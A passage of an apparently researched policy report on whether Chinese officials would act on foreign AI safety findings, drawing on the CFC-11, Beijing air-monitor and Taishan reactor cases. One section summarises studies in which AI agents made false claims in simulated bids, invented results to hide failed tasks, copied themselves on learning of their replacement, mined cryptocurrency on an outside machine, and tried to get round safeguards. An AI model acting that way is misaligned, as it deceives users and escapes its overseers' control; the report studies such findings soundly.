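Fangcun's work meets several of the conditions for checking. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API and said it had received no money, free computing power or special access from the company. Reuters dates the tests to 4–25 October, but DeepSeek released the version tested on 17 October. The runs before that date may have covered the older models that Fangcun used for comparison.

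DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, but state media received the work warmly. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said the evaluation did not mean his group had found problems "specific to DeepSeek", and that the group hoped to highlight challenges common to large models. He added that open-weight models are easier for outsiders to examine. Li has a business interest in independent testing, but his wording shows how a critical result about a leading Chinese company can appear in a state newspaper without looking like an attack.

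### Other Chinese tests of agents

Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents for its autumn report on Chinese AI agents. It identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. Chinese institutions or companies produced these five:

| Source | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Beihang University, Peking University, the University of Nottingham Ningbo China and 360 AI Security Lab | Made false claims in simulated bids for contracts |
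| Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Hid failed tasks by inventing results and files |
| Fudan University | Copied an Alibaba-powered system to another computing environment after learning of its replacement |
| Developers of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba | Connected to an outside machine and used computing power to mine cryptocurrency |
| DeepSeek | Tried to forge user requests and get round safeguards during training |

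In the bidding experiment, at least one false claim appeared in 88% of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 88% with Moonshot's Kimi-K2. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models behaved similarly in the same test, so the result does not single out Chinese companies, which probably makes it easier for a Chinese official to accept.

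Most of these cases came from controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet by itself. Reuters was also looking for worrying cases, so the 20 studies are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. A Chinese official could still find domestic evidence in them for some of what foreign testers report. The AI safety framework published in September under the CAC's guidance also lists deceiving evaluators and concealing capabilities as risks.

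Foreign testers agree more closely with Chinese researchers than with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) about which risks to test for. In *Import AI 422*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) found an almost one-to-one overlap between the risks in a Shanghai AI Laboratory study and those that American companies test for. Lingua Sinica's *china chatbot 26* objected that the Shanghai paper, written in English, did not count politically sensitive answers as a safety risk, although they are a substantial part of the CAC's tests. A Chinese scientist might therefore recognise a foreign finding at once, while a CAC official trained in content assessment might need that scientist to explain it.

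The number of such scientists has grown. The Cognitive Revolution cites a Concordia AI database showing that Chinese AI safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50–60 a month by mid-2026.

### How few releases have a published safety result

For most Chinese models, officials have no public domestic safety result to compare with a foreign one. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Nine of those results, about 1% of all releases, were available at or before launch.

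SemiAnalysis counted only specific findings about a named model, on matters such as harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. General statements that a company had tested a model did not count. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, SemiAnalysis also did not extend a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions, and 116 of the 857 were research models. A company that releases many small variants will therefore score badly even if it tests its main model well, and SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety.

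The count covers only published results, so it cannot show that companies failed to test. It also comes without a comparable figure for American developers. A ministry might get unpublished results by asking the company, and these would help it judge a foreign claim. Outsiders cannot get results this way, and the lack of published results gives them another reason to distrust Chinese assurances.

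The gap in public testing is widest in the areas that foreign institutes care about most. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. The agent studies that Reuters found partly cover loss of control. On whether a model can help with attacks or weapons, a foreign finding may be the only detailed public evidence, which makes independent replication more important.

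### How the sender would affect the reception

No study has compared how Chinese officials receive the same result from different senders. The judgments in this table are inferences from the statements and tests above and from each sender's position.

| Sender | Belief in the measurement | Trust in the motive |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Fairly high if the weights and test are public | Lowest |
| UK AISI | Fairly high, and easier to check where it uses shared software | Low to moderate |
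| Government institute in a third country | Depends on its technical reputation | Moderate |
| Foreign university | High if it publishes its method and data | Moderate, lower with US government funding |
| Chinese group that repeats the test | Highest | Highest, unless the group competes with the developer |

Chinese authorities would find CAISI hard to trust mainly because they would suspect its motives. Its brief is to assess "adversary AI", and its parent department restricts chip sales to China. A precise, repeatable result from CAISI could still persuade a Chinese engineer, but an official would take a political risk by citing it as the reason for acting against a Chinese company.

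Chinese readers have less reason to distrust UK AISI than CAISI, but the two published their Kimi K3 results jointly, so readers may attribute American motives to UK AISI too. They would probably find a separate British report more credible, even if it had the same numbers.

A country outside the dispute might be more credible still, especially one like Singapore that has already worked with a Chinese institute. But a smaller institute may have less computing power for long cyber tests, and Chinese officials would want to know whether it had found the danger itself or was forwarding an American result.

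Universities can offer a Chinese co-author, which governments usually can't. Chinese universities and the Ningbo campus of a British university already worked together on the bidding experiment. Chinese researchers who help design a test can vouch for it at home, but they would also bear more of the risk if the result embarrassed a leading company. The developer could also release its next model before an academic journal published the result.

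Having a Chinese group repeat the test would answer the most objections. The group could present the result as its own, and officials would not have to rely on a foreigner. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT or a company like Fangcun would probably do the work, though CAICT might confirm the result only in private.

Developers could also check foreign results themselves. Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi have begun setting up in-house safety evaluation teams, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad. Such a team could repeat a foreign test faster than outsiders and would have access to the unreleased version of the model. But it would be evaluating its employer's product, so a regulator would have good reason to ask for the test logs as well as the conclusion.

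## How China received foreign warnings about ozone, air quality and a reactor

No public record traces a foreign finding that a Chinese AI model is dangerous from the first warning to action by a Chinese authority, but such records exist for warnings in some other fields. Foreigners have measured a banned gas coming from eastern China, published readings of Beijing's air, and reported a fault in a reactor in Guangdong. Each time, Chinese officials or companies at first objected or played the matter down, and later acted.

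### CFC-11 emissions, 2018 to 2021

CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries agreed to stop producing such gases by 2010. In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before.

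In its simplest form, their reasoning is a balance. The emissions in a year are

E = ΔB + B/τ,

where B is the amount of the gas in the atmosphere, ΔB is its change over the year (negative while the gas declines) and τ is its average lifetime, about 57.5 years. If the lifetime stays the same and the decline slows, somebody must be emitting more. With a more detailed version of this balance, the researchers estimated that emissions had risen by 13 ± 5 gigagrams a year, or about 25%. A gigagram is 1,000 tonnes. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

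Other measurements narrowed down the source. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to a source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, high autumn readings of CFC-11 had begun to coincide with high readings of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. The researchers named that region but no country, and cautioned that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the apparent rise. In 2019 Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced increased emissions to eastern China.

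The finding reached China through the scientific press, a campaign group and a treaty meeting. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), which campaigns against environmental crime, had evidence that 18 companies in 10 provinces were using CFC-11 to make foam (*New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*). EIA sent Chinese authorities the names of ten companies on 19 and 22 June 2018 and nine more on 6 July, then handed out its report at a meeting of the treaty's parties that began on 11 July. This sequence comes from *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024), which is based partly on notes taken at the meeting.

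The European Union put the matter on the agenda. Japan said that if some developing countries were still producing the gas, it might struggle to maintain its current payments to the fund that helps such countries comply. China is the fund's largest recipient. According to IISD (2018), an institute that reports on treaty talks, delegates agreed to "definitively quantify, locate and halt these emissions".

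China supported the discussion but denounced EIA. Its delegation called EIA's accusations baseless and its methods of collecting evidence illegal, and said that inspectors had so far found no sign of CFC-11 at nine of the 19 companies. The delegation praised the scientific paper and suggested that scientists could informally tell the countries concerned about their findings before publishing. EIA had given notice before publicly accusing companies, but only about three weeks for the first companies it named and five days for the rest.

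In the same month, July 2018, the environment ministry demolished two underground factories, and a third followed in May 2019, according to China's own account, reproduced in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Inspectors visited 1,172 companies in the autumn of 2018 and 656 the next summer. The first campaign ended with fines totalling 1.4 million yuan for six companies. The ministry also built testing laboratories, gave provinces portable detectors, and stationed inspectors at all 16 plants that generate the main raw material as a by-product.

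Two networks of foreign and international measuring stations make it possible to check the results without relying on Chinese figures. The estimates below, in gigagrams a year, come from *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021) by NOAA, the US agency that runs one of the networks.

| Period | Global emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
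| Elevated years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global fall, with a wide margin of error. Nobody has located the rest, because large parts of the world have too few stations.

It is less clear how much of the fall the warning caused. Inspectors found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at the illegal factories, while emissions from eastern China had risen by some 7,000 tonnes a year. Either the inspectors missed most of the producers or most had already stopped. Measurements of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China declined during 2017 and 2018, so some of the fall may have come before the warning. The campaign may still have scared owners into closing workshops that inspectors never found, and it made returning to the gas riskier.

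The Chinese government also became more receptive to EIA, its accuser. It invited the group to discuss enforcement and to attend a public event in 2019, and Yang found that the government's measures met every suggestion in EIA's report. By then the government had admitted to the other parties that its monitoring of these gases was "extremely weak", but it was never formally blamed.

### The US embassy's air monitor in Beijing

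In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed an air monitor and began posting hourly readings on Twitter (Jha and La Nauze, 2022, *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits*). The monitor measured PM2.5, particles small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. Beijing's government published figures only for larger particles, which are less dangerous.

The embassy published the numbers on fine particles without sending a warning to any Chinese office, and people in Beijing who wanted this information relied on them.

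Chinese officials complained that the embassy's readings would "confuse" the public, according to a leaked 2009 US cable described in Earthjustice's *Monday Reads*. Dialogue Earth, a site that covers the environment in China, reported that the city's environment bureau called the measurements hype and argued that nobody should judge the air by a foreign embassy's data. The bureau was partly right, since one monitor on one roof cannot represent a whole city. But the device was the only continuous PM2.5 monitor that the US Environmental Protection Agency accepted for use in the United States. Beijing's own assessments were also open to criticism because they relied on a selected subset of the city's stations.

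Beijing began publishing its own PM2.5 readings in January 2012, more than three years after the embassy started. China added PM2.5 to its national air-quality standard the same year. By 2015 official stations were measuring it in other large cities, so researchers could compare official and US consulate readings hour by hour.

Public alarm kept growing after the first official figures appeared. The Service to America Medals, an award programme for US civil servants, described schools cancelling outdoor activities in 2013, some middle-class families leaving the country, and a "heated internal debate" about tougher controls. ADST, which collects American diplomats' recollections, credits the monitor with prompting Chinese agencies to act. Both accounts come from American organisations that have reason to present the US role favourably. Beijing's residents could also see the smog themselves,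 though they learned from the readings how dangerous it was.

The economists Jha and La Nauze tried to measure the effect of such monitors worldwide. By 2020, 50 cities in 36 countries had one. They used satellite data on 466 cities to compare changes in pollution between cities with and without monitors. According to an article reposted on Slashdot, PM2.5 fell by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre more in the cities with monitors.

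That is an average over many countries, so it does not show the effect in Beijing. Stanford Social Innovation Review noted that few of the cities had local monitoring before, and new information probably has the most effect in such places. The estimate also looks small compared with China's later progress. IQAir's *How the U.S. State Department started a Chinese environmental movement* puts the fall in the country's average PM2.5 between 2018 and 2024 at about ten micrograms. IQAir sells monitoring equipment and prefers to credit the embassy, but most of a fall that large must have come from Chinese policy and changes in industry. The readings may have helped to start that policy.

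### The Taishan reactor, 2021

The Taishan nuclear plant stands about 130 kilometres west of Hong Kong. The state company China General Nuclear (CGN) owns 51% of it, the French utility EDF 30% and a Guangdong utility 19%, according to World Nuclear News' *CGN takes Taishan 1 offline following fuel failure*. EDF's subsidiary Framatome designed the reactors and helps run them. In 2021 radioactive gases built up in the water that cools unit 1's fuel, a sign of damaged fuel rods.

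Framatome took the problem to the US government because CGN was on the US Entity List, and Framatome needed a waiver to send the plant technical data and help. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company contacted the US Department of Energy in late May, applied for the waiver on 3 June and asked for a faster decision on 8 June. In its last memo, Framatome cited "an imminent radiological threat to the site and to the public".

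According to CNN, which obtained the letters, Framatome also accused the Chinese safety authority of raising the permitted radiation levels outside the plant to avoid a shutdown (carried in WTOP's *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility*, 2021). US officials did not think the plant was at crisis point. They discussed the situation with the French government and were in contact with the Chinese government, according to BNN Bloomberg.

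CGN first replied on 13 June that the unit was running at full power and had released no radiation (World Nuclear News' *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1*). Three days later the nuclear regulator confirmed a fault. It estimated that about five of more than 60,000 fuel rods had damaged cladding, and called this a common phenomenon. The estimated share was less than 0.01%, against a design limit of 0.25%. The environment ministry, to which the regulator belongs, denied any leak. According to the state magazine Beijing Review, the ministry also denied raising the radiation limits outside the plant, and said the regulator had approved only limits for certain noble gases.

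Meanwhile, EDF had used its rights as a shareholder to request an extraordinary meeting of the plant's board, at which the managers would present all the data and the decisions needed, according to World Nuclear News' *Operator to decide on Taishan 1 outage, says EDF*. The operating company had the authority to decide whether to stop the reactor. CGN took unit 1 offline for repair at the end of July, about six weeks after the news broke, but maintained that both units had always operated safely.

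Framatome was therefore right about the damaged fuel. The evidence for an imminent threat is much weaker, and Framatome had a reason to use strong words because it wanted an American agency to act quickly. Whether the limits were changed improperly remains in dispute. Pressure from the French shareholder, the publicity or the operator's own readings could have led to the shutdown, and the public record does not show which of these did.

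### What differed between the cases

The entries under cost and domestic constituency are partly inferences.

| Condition | CFC-11 | Beijing's air | Taishan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body with standing | Yes, and other parties pressed China there | None involved | Nuclear bodies existed, but the French owner pressed for the data |
| Independent repeat measurement | Two atmospheric networks, plus Chinese laboratory tests | Possible for anyone with a monitor | Difficult, because the operator held the data |
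| Domestic constituency | Small | Millions of residents | Worried people nearby, especially in Hong Kong |
| Commercial ties | Payments from the treaty's fund | None of importance | A French shareholder and designer |
| Cost of compliance | Low for the state, higher for foam makers | Very high | Lost output from one reactor |

The treaty mattered because it already defined what counted as a violation. China had promised to end production, its own law reflected the promise, and one ministry was in charge. The foreign scientists only had to show that somebody was breaking the rule. The meetings also let China answer to all the parties at once, which was probably easier than yielding to an American demand.

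There was no such forum for Beijing's air pollution, and the pollution was far more expensive to fix, yet the government still acted. Residents breathed the air and could compare the official description with the embassy's figures. The government took years to respond, and its first concession, publishing PM2.5 readings, cost little compared with cutting the pollution.

EDF could demand data from the Taishan plant because it owned almost a third of it. This commercial tie partly filled the role that a treaty or a public campaign played elsewhere. Foreign AI testers have no comparable right to demand data from a Chinese developer. The nearest equivalent might be a large foreign customer or cloud company that made safety information a condition of doing business.

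Export controls hindered the Taishan warning, and they could also hinder an American institute that wanted to send test software to a listed Chinese laboratory. Framatome had to describe the fault to a third government before it could help the operator, and the description then leaked. A tester who applied for a similar licence would also risk turning a private finding into a diplomatic dispute.

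Hostile first replies did not reliably predict what Chinese authorities would do. Officials attacked EIA in the same month that they demolished two factories, and Beijing eventually published the kind of data it had dismissed as hype. A foreign AI institute whose findings were publicly denied would therefore have reason to check the next model before concluding that its warning had been ignored.

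These three cases can suggest the five conditions but can't prove any of them, because too many other explanations are possible. All three also ended in some visible action, which is partly why they are well known. Warnings that Chinese officials ignored would leave less of a record, but such cases exist, as when China left crisis lines unanswered.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The CFC-11 studies depended on the gas mixing through the whole atmosphere, which let scientists measure it from Hawaii for years without anyone's permission and then measure its decline. Private copies of an AI model cannot be monitored this way. Outsiders can test whether the next release is safer, but they cannot measure how many people are running the old one or what they are doing with it.

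Safety findings about AI models can also require a faster response. CFC-11 emissions began rising around 2013, the first paper appeared in 2018, and emissions were back down in 2019. NOAA concluded that the world had still avoided a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer, because the damage built up slowly. For a model whose weights were already public, a response that took even a tenth as long would come too late.

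The foam partly resembles a released model. By 2019 eastern China held an estimated 75 gigagrams more CFC-11 in products than before 2013, and the gas will keep escaping from them despite inspections. But once production ends, that stock can only shrink, while anyone with a copy of a model can make more copies. The Taishan reactor is more like a hosted or unreleased model, because one company controlled it and could shut it down.

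The CFC-11 case also differs from that of AI models because the illegal producers were small hidden workshops, and closing them protected China's reputation with little harm to its industry. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the country's leading technology companies, and most of what foreign testers find in their models breaks no clear rule.

A Chinese laboratory can repeat a test on a published AI model within days. This gives AI testers one advantage over the atmospheric scientists, whose estimates for eastern China needed years of readings from stations in South Korea and Japan.
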